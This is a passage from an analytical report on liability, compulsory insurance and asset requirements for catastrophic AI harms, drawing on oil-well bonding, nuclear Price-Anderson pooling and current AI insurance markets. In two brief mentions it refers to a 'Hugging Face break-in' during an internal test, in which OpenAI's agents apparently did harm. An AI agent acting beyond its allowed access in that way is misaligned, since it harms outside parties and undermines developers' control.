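### Bonds that are too small and wells that change hands

The law did not permanently solve the problem. Bonds covered only one-sixth of Texas's cleanup costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that bonds in 11 of the 13 states studied were too small to cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well. Christi Craddick, the head of the Railroad Commission, said that new orphan wells were appearing faster than the state could plug them (Texas Tribune, *Texas has thousands of abandoned oil and gas wells*, 2025).

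A company can also avoid the cost of plugging a well by selling it to a firm that will never pay. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. Wells that earned little were especially likely to be sold, often to smaller firms. Among wells that had stopped producing, those that had been sold were five percentage points less likely to be plugged five years later. Some sales happen because a small firm with low costs can profitably run an old well for longer. But sold wells produced about as much overall as unsold wells, so lower costs probably do not explain the whole difference in plugging.

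Companies in other industries may respond to liability in a similar way. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers such as workplace exposure to toxic substances, which may cause disease decades later. A large company can transfer the hazardous work to a small one, which may have closed or run out of money by the time anyone sues. Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in American liability rules in the early 1970s to the number of small corporations entering risky industries, and concluded that companies might be splitting off hazardous work on a significant scale.

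Their evidence is less direct than Boomhower's because they observed new small firms and inferred why those firms existed. *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* (Hamilton, 1998) shows that tougher liability can attract new firms even if every firm can pay for the harm it causes. If the added liability falls most heavily on high-volume production, existing firms shrink and leave room for others. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared toxic releases across states and found that small firms might have specialised in riskier processes, though their number had not necessarily grown. It also found that strict liability reduced releases overall, at least when the analysis allowed for pollution possibly influencing which states adopted strict liability.

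### What an insurance mandate needs

Texas had to make bonds compulsory because a firm has little reason to insure against damages it will never pay. The amount of cover required also matters, as does whether the developer or the insurer pays first. The Texas law was meant to cover damage beyond a firm's own assets. Suppose a state made the $2 billion developer buy $3 billion of cover that paid out only after the developer's own money had gone. The $50 million precaution would reduce the developer's own expected losses by $20 million and, if the insurer priced the cover in line with the risk, its premiums by $30 million. Together, these savings would just equal the cost of the precaution. With only $1 billion of cover, they would total $30 million, and the developer would refuse to take the precaution.

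This arrangement also gives the developer some reason to take the precaution even if the insurer cannot tell whether it has. The developer would get no discount, but its own $2 billion would still be at risk, whereas a policy that covered the whole $10 billion from the first dollar would leave it with nothing at risk. For this reason, Trout notes, Weil prefers cover that starts after a developer's assets run out.

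An insurance mandate can make an AI developer more careful only if the premium depends on the developer's conduct. Texas insurers could look at a driller's past violations and compare it with thousands of broadly similar firms. An insurer covering catastrophic AI accidents before any had happened would have no such record, so it would need access to the developer's tests, security and staff to judge the risk.

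Compulsory insurance does not work without liability either. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, a response to a California working group on frontier AI whose draft report had suggested that encouraging insurance could make companies internalise risks. They argued that premiums stop reflecting the risk if a developer will not be held liable, whether because of gaps in the law, a liability shield or weak enforcement. In the running example, if a legal defence meant that claimants could expect to collect only 40% of the $10 billion harm, the fair premium for full cover would be $80 million without the precaution and $40 million with it. The developer would refuse the precaution even with compulsory insurance, because it would have to spend $50 million to save $40 million.

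This was less of a problem in Texas because an operator's duty to plug its wells is clear. Weil and Arnold also argue that a tax on AI risk is impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. That objection applies to insurance too, since an insurer has to set a price before any harm occurs, though the insurer loses its own money if its estimate is too low.

### Asset requirements

A state could instead require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, compares this policy with mandatory insurance. Both can discourage firms that cannot pay for harm from starting dangerous activities, and both can make them more careful.

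The main advantage of an asset requirement is that nobody has to monitor the firm's precautions. If a state required AI developers to hold $5 billion in assets, each would have enough at stake under strict liability to take the precaution in the running example. The $2 billion developer would have to raise another $3 billion or shut down, whereas compulsory insurance would let it stay in business by paying a premium.

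Shavell assumes that a firm can make an accident less likely. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, examine the case in which it can make an accident less severe, and find that banning judgment-proof parties may be best. Trout concludes from the two papers that asset requirements may be better for preventing accidents and insurance for limiting their size. An AI developer can make an accident less likely, for example by testing a model before release, and less severe, for example by preparing to shut it down quickly, so this theory doesn't settle which policy suits AI.

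A poor firm has one extra incentive to take care, because claimants can't take money it has already spent on safety. The effect is tiny for rare disasters. If the $2 billion developer spends $50 million on the precaution, it has $1.95 billion left to lose. Its expected liability falls from $40 million to $19.5 million, a saving only $500,000 larger than in the original calculation.

### Whether AI developers could pay

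The largest AI developers are much richer than the $2 billion firm in the example. In Trout's 2025 figures, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion. In September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A source cited by Reuters said Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, more than Trout's figure for the company's total value.

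Both companies' valuations far exceed $10 billion, but they are estimates of future profits, based on the price of the latest shares sold, rather than cash that could pay for a harm of that size. A disaster could drive away customers and investors just when the company needed cash. Trout notes that AI startups have few physical assets apart from computing equipment, which they may rent. Most of their value lies in algorithms, reputation and skilled staff, who can leave for a competitor because California does not enforce non-compete clauses. In a bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets would collect before accident victims.

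A company's valuation can still deter it from taking risks, even if none of that value would go to victims. If an accident destroyed half of OpenAI's value, its shareholders would lose $700 billion whether or not anyone sued. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore each probably stand to lose more than $5 billion from an accident the public blamed on them, which is enough to justify the precaution in the running example.

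A $5 trillion harm is different, because it is more than three times OpenAI's valuation. Suppose delaying a model would cost $25 billion and cut the chance of such a harm from 2% to 1%. The delay would prevent $50 billion of expected harm. But shareholders who could lose at most their $1.4 trillion would gain only $14 billion from it, so they would prefer to release the model without delay. They would still pay for a $50 million precaution that had the same effect. For the richest developers, then, limited assets weaken the incentive to take very expensive precautions against very large harms.

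Trout asked whether developers could pay $20 billion, which he considered the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could. He expected many startups to go bankrupt, possibly including Anthropic and OpenAI, though he said those two might be able to raise more money. Both companies' growth since 2025 makes it much less likely that a $20 billion liability would bankrupt them. Trout left out larger harms because insurance could do little about them. By his figures, all American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in surplus funds, less than a quarter of a $5 trillion loss.

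The Texas evidence applies more directly to small developers. A company with a few dozen employees might adapt a powerful model for a dangerous use and have almost no assets to lose. A large developer could also put a risky project in a separate, poorly funded subsidiary, and courts normally make a parent company pay for its subsidiary's harm only in unusual circumstances. An insurance mandate would therefore have to base the required cover on what a model could do, not on the size of the company that runs it. Otherwise risky models might end up with the firms least able to pay, as old oil wells have.

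### When insurance reduces risk

Trout used to argue that AI developers should have to buy insurance mainly because they might be unable to pay for the harm they cause. He changes his mind in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, partly because he doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. He now thinks other problems matter more. Developers are racing for market share, and safety research is expensive upfront and also helps competitors who did not pay for it. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident, and one developer's disaster could damage the whole industry's reputation.

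According to Trout, insurance reduces harm only under two conditions. First, the firm's decisions must be distorted in a way that an insurer can correct. He expects this mostly for rare accidents that cause more than $100 million of harm to outsiders, because customers already press companies to fix faulty products. Second, the insurer's efforts to reduce risk must outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. Car insurers, for example, have jointly funded research into crash safety. But insurers competing for customers sometimes charge too little for dangerous risks, and some have encouraged clients to treat safety as a formality or hide information.

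Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier AI considerably safer, but is unlikely to without a mandate. He wants the mandate to cover catastrophic risks at a few major developers and exclude routine claims. Ideally, these developers would all buy cover from a single specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, in an arrangement similar to the pooled liability of American nuclear operators. Because the mutual would insure the whole industry, it could fund safety research without worrying that competitors would benefit. Trout would not let a developer satisfy the mandate by buying cover from an insurer that it alone owned, since the risk would stay inside the same corporate group.

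His argument relies mainly on economic theory, and he does not estimate how much harm the mandate would prevent. A mutual might also be too lenient, because the developers that owned it would be setting their own safety standards. But each developer would have to help pay for the others' accidents, which would give it a financial reason to object if a competitor took too many risks.

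## Nuclear power's compulsory insurance as a model for AI

American nuclear operators already share liability much as Trout wants AI developers to. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of every large reactor must insure it, and if an accident costs more than the plant's policy covers, the owners of all the other reactors help pay. In return, the law limits how much the industry can owe.

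### How the Price-Anderson system works

In the 1950s insurers would cover a nuclear plant for at most $60 million, and the threat of much larger claims deterred companies from building reactors. Congress added a government guarantee of $500 million and limited total liability for an accident to $560 million. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how the industry took over the government's share. In 1975 Congress began replacing the guarantee with payments from reactor owners. By November 1982 there were 80 large reactors, enough for private money to cover the full $560 million, and the limit has since risen with the amount the industry can raise.

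Each site must now carry $500 million of liability insurance, the most that private insurers offer. A single pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all the policies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.1 million in 2025.

If damage to the public exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme owe equal shares of the excess. These payments, known in the law as retrospective premiums, are collected after the accident. Owners can owe up to $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if that is not enough, for a maximum of $165.9 million. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the insurance and retrospective premiums together come to about $16.3 billion per accident, which is the legal limit on the industry's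 liability. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any one year.

The operator's insurance pays for an accident no matter who was at fault, an arrangement known as *channelling*. The policy covers anyone who may have contributed to the accident, except the federal government. If a faulty valve caused a leak, victims could sue the valve's manufacturer, but the plant's policy would pay. Suppliers therefore need much less nuclear insurance of their own, and insurers can commit most of the money they are willing to risk to the plant's policy. The disadvantage is that suppliers have less to lose from making faulty parts.

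After a severe release of radiation beyond the site, the operator and its insurers must give up most of their legal defences, including the argument that the operator took proper care. This amounts to strict liability for the worst accidents. Victims still have to prove that the radiation caused their injuries, which can be difficult for a disease as common as cancer.

If the damage exceeds the cap, victims depend on Congress. *Senate Report 109-99* explains that Congress would "thoroughly review" the accident and take whatever action was necessary. The Act sets out a procedure for this but does not specify where the money would come from, so Congress could charge taxpayers, the nuclear industry or both.

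### Who would pay for a $5 billion and a $50 billion accident

The table assumes an accident at a single reactor. It counts legal costs as part of the damage because they come out of the same funds.

| Who pays | $5 billion accident | $50 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's insurers | $500 million | $500 million |
| Owners of the 95 reactors | $4.5 billion ($47 million per reactor) | $15.8 billion ($166 million per reactor) |
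| Nobody, unless Congress acts | Nothing | $33.7 billion |

After the $5 billion accident, owners would pay their shares over two years. The company whose reactor failed would owe the same amount for it as other owners would owe for each working reactor. After the $50 billion accident, two-thirds of the damage would have no guaranteed payer, and the levy would take nearly seven years to collect. In both cases, a federal court would have to approve a plan for which claims to pay first, because payments would exceed 15% of the shared fund.

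The result would be different if several reactors failed together, as three did at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for such an accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion, because owners would owe a separate levy for each failed reactor. The industry would then cover almost all of a $50 billion loss, at nearly $500 million for each reactor in the scheme. Even that might not be enough, since damage to the public from Fukushima has exceeded $90 billion, and Arceneaux and colleagues put the accident's damages at more than $200 billion.

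### Three Mile Island and the evidence on safety

The worst American nuclear accident, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, cost insurers far less than the limit. They advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated, reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action by people who lived near the plant. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. In total the insurers paid about $71 million, $42 million in compensation and $29 million in expenses. The plant's own policy covered this, and no American accident has yet required the levy.

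Cleaning up the reactor cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times as much as the claims. Operators therefore have a strong reason to prevent a meltdown even if they ignore their liability to the public.

Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that nuclear insurers also act as private safety regulators. American Nuclear Insurers sends specialised engineers to inspect plants and make recommendations to the operators. A mutual insurer owned by the utilities requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which also inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility's chief executive and chief operating officer did not heed warnings, INPO took the warnings to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which led to both executives' dismissal.

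That episode is good evidence that operators can discipline one another, but it is harder to say how much safer they have made the industry. Trout cites studies that found INPO very effective, but he doesn't estimate how many accidents its inspections prevented. The industry founded INPO after Three Mile Island, when it also faced stricter regulation and public distrust. Trout lists fragile public trust and the constant threat of regulation among the reasons self-regulation worked.

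Insurers' claims records have improved, which is consistent with his argument. Insurers set aside about three-quarters of each premium to pay claims, and ten years later they refund part of it based on the whole industry's claims record. Arceneaux and colleagues report that operators got back 22% of the money set aside from 1989 premiums and 92% of the money from 2008. But we can't tell from these refunds how much of the improvement came from insurers' inspections and how much from the NRC's rules. The refunds also provide little evidence about catastrophic risk, because the claims behind them were all comparatively small. From 1957 to 2018, insurers paid a total of only about $522 million in claims and expenses.

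### Whether the cap weakens care

Critics of the Act call the cap an unjustified subsidy. They say it lowers the industry's insurance costs, shields it from the full cost of the worst accidents and distorts the energy market. An industry that will never have to pay the last $33.7 billion of a $50 billion loss may build too many reactors and spend too little on preventing the largest accidents.

Supporters reply that the Act gives victims a secure source of money, and possibly pays them faster than ordinary lawsuits would, at little cost to taxpayers. A utility with $2 billion could pay only that much of a $10 billion loss on its own, but under the Act victims could collect all of it. Trout adds that bankruptcy already limits every company's liability. He thinks a cap well above what the company could pay, combined with compulsory insurance, is an improvement.

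The Act provides well for compensation but only partly encourages care, because it spreads the cost of an accident so widely. Suppose the firm in the running example is a utility with $2 billion in assets and one reactor. (The 2% risk is far too high for a real reactor, but it makes the comparison easier.) After a $10 billion accident, insurers would pay $500 million and each of the 95 reactors would owe $100 million. The $50 million precaution would reduce the utility's expected levy by only $1 million, compared with a saving of $20 million if it faced the claims alone. Insurers would save $5 million in expected claims, but even if they passed all of this on through lower premiums, the utility would save only $6 million in total and would still refuse the precaution.

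The owners of the other 94 reactors would save $94 million between them, so they have good reason to make the utility take the precaution. This is the economic case for mutual monitoring. Such monitoring requires an organisation such as INPO because an owner with one reactor would gain only $1 million, too little to justify policing the whole industry alone.

Premiums and levies do less to reward an operator's care. Arceneaux and colleagues explain that a reactor's size and location usually affect its premium most, though insurers also adjust for its operating record. The levy does not depend on how well a reactor is run.

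### Trout's proposal for AI

Trout would make frontier developers liable in a similar way for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. A law might define them by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the involvement of biological or nuclear weapons, or damage to critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify as a near miss, but OpenAI would owe damages only for the harm its agents did.

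Much would depend on how an insurable AI incident is defined, because claims for anything else would remain under ordinary law. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), which discusses the limits of the nuclear model, warns of disputes over this definition and over how much cover to require for incidents of different severity. Nuclear policies avoid much of this difficulty because they cover a particular physical hazard, the dangerous properties of nuclear material.

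Under Trout's proposal, a developer would be liable even if it had taken care, though it could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it. Liability would be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer. Trout thinks developers can usually prevent catastrophes more cheaply than the businesses that use their models, especially as models act more independently. Exclusive liability would also reduce litigation and let insurers concentrate their money on a few policies.

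However, Price-Anderson channels claims to the company that runs the plant and protects the company that designed the reactor, whereas Trout would channel claims to the AI developer and protect many of the companies that use its models. Under Trout's proposal, a power company that connected a model to its control system without basic safeguards would owe other victims nothing for the resulting blackout. The developer could refuse to supply careless customers, but only if it knew what each of them was doing.

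Trout recommends compulsory insurance partly because a premium turns an uncertain future loss into a definite cost now, which even a developer that underestimates the danger cannot ignore. He thinks insurers would have to pool their money to cover catastrophes, as nuclear insurers do. He also expects them to model how accidents might happen, inspect developers and lobby for stricter rules.

He would cap liability to keep premiums affordable. He suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would mainly reduce how much AI companies develop, without making them more careful, because further increases in liability would probably add little to spending on preventing rare catastrophes. This is plausible for ordinary precautions. A developer liable for $200 billion and able to pay it would spend up to $2 billion to cut the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. Few tests or safeguards cost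 that much, so doubling the cap would seldom change whether a developer adopts them.

The argument is weaker for small reductions in risk and for delays. A safeguard that cut the chance of a $1 trillion harm by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $1 billion to society but only $200 million to a developer whose liability was capped at $200 billion. Postponing a release can also cost billions. Trout would probably count a postponement as less activity, but less activity is the right result if a model's expected harm exceeds its benefits. He offers no data on how developers' safety spending responds to liability.

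It is also unclear who would provide the money. The $200 billion cap is ten times what Trout later gave as the limit of commercial insurance for one company. He suggests the government could insure disasters that the market can't cover and charge premiums according to risk. These premiums would work like a tax on expected harm and be just as hard to set. The cap might even reduce what victims could collect from a company valued as highly as OpenAI.

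### Making developers pay for each other's disasters

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025), an article on the legal site Lawfare, proposes a levy without an underlying layer of compulsory insurance. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Friedman bases the idea on American state guaranty funds, through which insurance companies pay the customers of an insurer that has failed. A formula would set each developer's share according to how risky it was, using measures such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI.

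To prevent carelessness, Friedman prefers to make the responsible developer use up its own money before its competitors contribute. The developer then has at least as strong an incentive to be careful as under ordinary liability, unlike a nuclear operator, which shares costs with its competitors as soon as its insurance runs out. But Friedman would consider exceptions if letting a developer fail might interrupt important safety work or send its staff and technology to a less scrupulous company.

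Whether the developers would monitor each other depends on what they stand to gain. Suppose the $2 billion developer in the running example has five richer competitors that would share the remaining $8 billion of a $10 billion harm equally. The $50 million precaution would save the developer $20 million in expected payments and each competitor $16 million. If each competitor contributed $6 million, the developer would break even and each competitor would be $10 million better off.

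Each competitor would rather let the others contribute. But if one refused, the other four could each pay $7.5 million and still gain $8.5 million. Free-riding is therefore manageable when there are only a few developers, provided they can agree on what needs doing and check that it happens. This may be difficult because AI companies guard their methods closely. They might also expect to win customers from a competitor that suffered a disaster, which would offset some of what they had to pay.

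The responsible developer could free-ride in a different way if the others started paying before it ran out of money. If they took over after the first $1 billion, the precaution would save the $2 billion developer only $10 million. Friedman replies that the cost of its carelessness would at least fall on companies that can put pressure on it, rather than on victims, as under current law. He also suggests treating the others' payments as loans to the responsible developer.

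Friedman wants the formula for sharing costs to reward safer companies, but the formula uses computing power, model size and revenue, which mostly measure how big a developer is. Spending $50 million on testing would not change any of them. A better formula would include the results of independent safety audits, although someone would then have to decide which audits to trust.

Friedman expects developers to respond by agreeing on safety practices, sharing safety tools and perhaps forming mutual insurers. He believes existing antitrust law would allow genuine safety agreements, but he would add an explicit exemption to remove doubt. An exemption could also make it easier for established companies to delay releases together or shut out new competitors. Both can be legitimate ways to reduce a shared risk, so a regulator might struggle to tell safety cooperation from a cartel. This danger would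 be smaller if the law allowed agreements about tests and security but required government approval for agreements about release dates or new entrants.

Shared liability gives developers a reason to look for problems at each other's companies before a disaster, but it could also make them less willing to expose those problems afterwards. They would all save money if the victims lost in court, so a developer that knew of warning signs at a competitor would have a reason to keep quiet. INPO could report a badly run utility to a regulator that already supervised it. Friedman's scheme would probably need a similar regulator, or at least a duty to report serious incidents.

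Friedman acknowledges that the scheme depends on courts holding developers liable. Whatever formula it uses, the scheme is also limited by how much AI companies can pay. He cites estimates of $125 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion in costs to the United States from the coronavirus pandemic. The richest AI companies together might be able to pay for a disaster on the scale of Katrina, but they could not pay for a pandemic.

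### Where the analogy fails

Nuclear insurers have so little experience of serious accidents that they set premiums mainly by judgment. But the 95 reactors they assess all do the same job, and engineers can trace how radiation might escape from one. A single AI model, by contrast, may write software for a bank, answer medical questions and help to run a laboratory. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues support the comparison with nuclear power in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) but acknowledge that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem unclear. They think developers could adapt the nuclear industry's safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe.

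There are also far fewer frontier developers than reactors to share the cost. At $166 million each, 95 reactors could contribute $15.8 billion. Six developers would have to pay $2.6 billion each to raise the same amount. The scheme would depend on developers being able to pay after a disaster that might have damaged the whole industry. If some reactor owners fail to pay after an accident, American Nuclear Insurers will advance at most $30 million, which would cover very little of the $2.6 billion owed by an AI developer that defaulted.

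A reactor stays in one place, so insurers can estimate how many people live nearby and what their property is worth. An AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can be copied and used anywhere. If someone steals them or the developer publishes them, neither the developer nor its insurer can inspect or shut down every copy. A nuclear operator stays insured while it dismantles its plant, but an AI developer may never be able to withdraw a published model from use. The model could also cause harm in any country, and AI has no equivalent of the international conventions on nuclear compensation.

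Nuclear liability covers some harm by outsiders, including theft and sabotage. Kierans and colleagues point out that operators remain responsible if poor security allowed the harm, and they would apply the same principle to AI developers. The principle works well for stolen weights but is harder to apply to harm by ordinary customers, because a nuclear operator can keep strangers away from its reactor while a developer sells millions of them access to its models. Insurers are wary of deliberate harm even in the nuclear industry. Several companies left the nuclear pool after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the pool can offer its present terrorism cover only because the government reinsures it.

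An AI developer may also lose less of its own property in a disaster than a nuclear operator would. A meltdown destroys the operator's reactor, whereas an AI model that helps cause a blackout may leave its developer's computers and software intact. The developer could lose customers, investors and permission to operate, but it would not lose a billion-dollar machine and have to clean up the wreckage. An AI scheme would therefore have to rely more on premiums, inspections and liability to make developers careful.

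Reactors change slowly, so an inspection can remain useful for years. An AI developer may release several models in a year, each with abilities that its insurer has never assessed. It may also use a model internally for a long time before selling it, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test. Cover would therefore have to begin before public release, and the insurer would need to reassess the risk whenever the developer trained a much more capable model. If insurance were compulsory, an insurer could stop a developer from using a new model by refusing to cover it. If there were only one insurance pool, as in the nuclear industry, the developer could not seek cover elsewhere.

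## What private insurers will and will not cover

An insurer that refuses to cover a dangerous model can influence its developer only if developers can get cover for safer models. Almost no AI developer can buy enough cover for catastrophic accidents, a problem Anthropic acknowledged in its IPO documents in 2026.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

On 26 October, Anthropic made public its registration statement, the description of its business and risks that it must file to list its shares in the United States. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that the harm from an AI catastrophe could be too large for any one insurer to cover, and perhaps for "the insurance industry in the aggregate". National Law Review reports that Anthropic also called the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving" and said it might be unable to insure some liabilities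 on reasonable terms, or at all.

Companies have a legal reason to make these warnings gloomy, since investors who knew about a risk find it harder to sue if it materialises. But people who sell AI insurance say much the same. In *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, the chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo says the biggest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on this scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks. That is 3% of the harm in the running example.

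Despite the warning, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest offering on record, selling its shares at $83 each on 18 November. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It could pay for a $10 billion harm itself, so it would have a reason to take the $50 million precaution even without insurance. But it could not spare all of its cash for victims, because it also has about $895 billion of commitments, mostly for computing, with nearly $70 billion due within a year. The shortage of insurance matters most for harms in the hundreds of billions of dollars and for small developers, though it also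 matters for *deployers*, the companies that use a model in a product or business.

### What makes a risk insurable

An insurer can cover losses far larger than any single premium because most of its customers will not claim in the same year. This works best when losses are independent and past claims show how often they happen and what they cost. It also helps if the insured have little to gain from carelessness and if the total loss has an upper limit. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a slightly longer list of conditions to AI.

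Everyday errors are fairly easy to insure. If a law firm's chatbot invents a legal citation, the mistake usually harms one client, is unrelated to errors at other firms, and costs an amount that a policy can cap. Leung and colleagues judge that invented answers, or hallucinations, meet every condition for insurability.

Even here, insurers have little experience to base prices on. None of the AI policies in the study has a published record of claims over time. Public incident lists are a poor substitute because they rarely show what an incident cost or how many similar systems ran without trouble. There is no record for catastrophes, and the most dangerous models may be the hardest to examine. Anthropic has restricted access to its Mythos model because of its reported ability to find and exploit software flaws. Pocock, writing for the insurance broker Gallagher, asks what it means for reinsurers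 (companies that insure insurers) when the outsiders they rely on cannot evaluate such a model.

Moral hazard depends on who buys the policy. Leung and colleagues think it is small when an insurer protects deployers against a fault in someone else's model, because deployers do not control how the developer builds it. Deployers can still be careless about checking the model's work. Moral hazard is larger when the developer buys the policy, because the developer controls how it builds the model. The same accident can therefore be easier to insure for many deployers than for the developer that caused it, as long as the deployers do not all claim at once.

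### Many separate faults and one shared fault

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses against a $1 million loss, and each has a 1% chance of suffering it in a given year. Expected claims are $100 million. If the losses are independent, about 100 businesses will claim. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from its average, is

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10 claims

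or $10 million. With $130 million available, the insurer could pay every claim in more than 99 years out of 100.

Now suppose that all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and that each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that causes all the losses at once. Expected claims are still $100 million a year, but on average the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The standard deviation is about $1 billion, a hundred times as large as when the losses are independent, and the insurer needs $10 billion available to pay the claims.

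Investors want a return on money they might lose. If they require an extra 5% a year on whatever the insurer holds beyond the expected claims, this adds $1.5 million to the insurer's costs for independent losses, and each business pays about $10,150. For the shared fault, it adds $495 million, and each business pays about $59,500 to insure against an expected loss of $10,000, so many would go without insurance.

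Selling more policies doesn't spread an insurer's risk if every insured business depends on the same model, because doubling the number of businesses doubles the cost of the worst year. If the losses are independent, doubling the number doubles expected claims but raises the standard deviation of total claims by only 41%.

Most AI risk lies between these extremes, since deployers use several models and a fault in one will not hurt all its users. But a few developers supply most businesses. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, whom Leung and colleagues cite, argues that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but cannot readily price a developer's mistake that hits many companies together. Insurers do cover hurricanes, which also produce many claims at once, but they can measure a hurricane's strength and spread their risk across regions. They have no comparable measure for a fault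 in a model, which can affect customers everywhere.

### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Most insurance for AI losses is *silent cover*, meaning that the policy neither names nor excludes those losses, so whether it pays depends on how it is interpreted. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls into this category, according to Hindustan Times.

National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* gives the example of software that writes up a doctor's consultations and invents a detail, which leads to a fatal misdiagnosis. If the doctor read the note and missed the error, the doctor's malpractice policy should pay. It is less clear whether that policy should pay if the software put the invented detail straight into a prescription and no human made a mistake.

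Insurers are now removing some of this cover. The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording much of the American industry uses. In July 2025 it published optional exclusions for generative AI, which insurers could apply from January 2026. The broadest removes cover from general liability policies, the basic policies most businesses hold, for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. The exclusion might apply to a later claim even if a contractor used AI for only one cost estimate on an otherwise ordinary job (Rosanes 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*).

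An insurance marketplace called Trades Coverage found 4,078 records of these exclusions in state filings by 31 July 2026, up from none a year earlier, and 2,369 were already in force. These figures don't count the customers who have lost cover, because a filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion in a state but doesn't require it to. AIG, for example, says it adopts the standard forms automatically. But Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes the rollout as limited and tells businesses to worry more about older exclusions, such as those for cyber incidents, that could also apply to AI claims.

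Some insurers have gone further than Verisk. W. R. Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI damage. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that exclusions were a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them.

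Exclusions affect deployers more directly than developers. Without coverage, a deployer with plenty of money would have to pay for its own AI accidents, so it has more reason to supervise the software. A deployer with little money might be no more careful than before, and its victims would lose their best source of payment. Developers may face pressure if uninsured deployers demand a promise to cover their losses, or if victims sue the developer because the deployer cannot pay. So far developers have made only narrow promises to cover such losses. Leung and colleagues explain that developers will not accept open-ended liability for everything their customers do with a model.

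### Policies written for AI

A few companies sell insurance that explicitly covers AI losses. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered a policy called aiSure, which backs a developer's promise to customers that a model will perform to an agreed standard. The company now offers limits of up to $50 million for model errors. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, covers up to $50 million for failures by AI agents, including hallucinations, copyright infringement and data leaks. Armilla covers similar failures up to $25 million, and Testudo began selling AI liability insurance to medium-sized businesses in January 2026.

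These limits are tiny compared with the $20 billion that Trout thought commercial insurers could provide for one company. He was estimating what the whole market might supply if insurers were confident about the risk, which they currently are not.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, for a total of 1,430 combinations. In 969 of these, the insurer had taken no public position or the product was irrelevant to the threat. In the remaining 461, insurers claimed explicit cover in 53%, were silent in 28% and excluded the threat in 20%. Eight products claimed to cover hallucinations. None covered losses that build up across many insurers when a shared model fails.

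The 53% figure probably overstates coverage, because the researchers relied on public materials, including advertising, and counted a threat as covered if a product page named it. Actual contracts can be narrower. According to Bloomberg Law, some cover a model only if it is listed in the policy and used for its declared purpose, while others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Applied strictly, that exclusion would rule out most language models.

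Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies that don't mention AI already cover much of this liability, and that cyber insurance also began with very small policies and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. This is a good reason to expect higher limits for ordinary AI errors, but a weaker reason to expect cover for catastrophes, since insurers in a larger market would still have to find the money to pay for many losses at once.

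### What underwriters test

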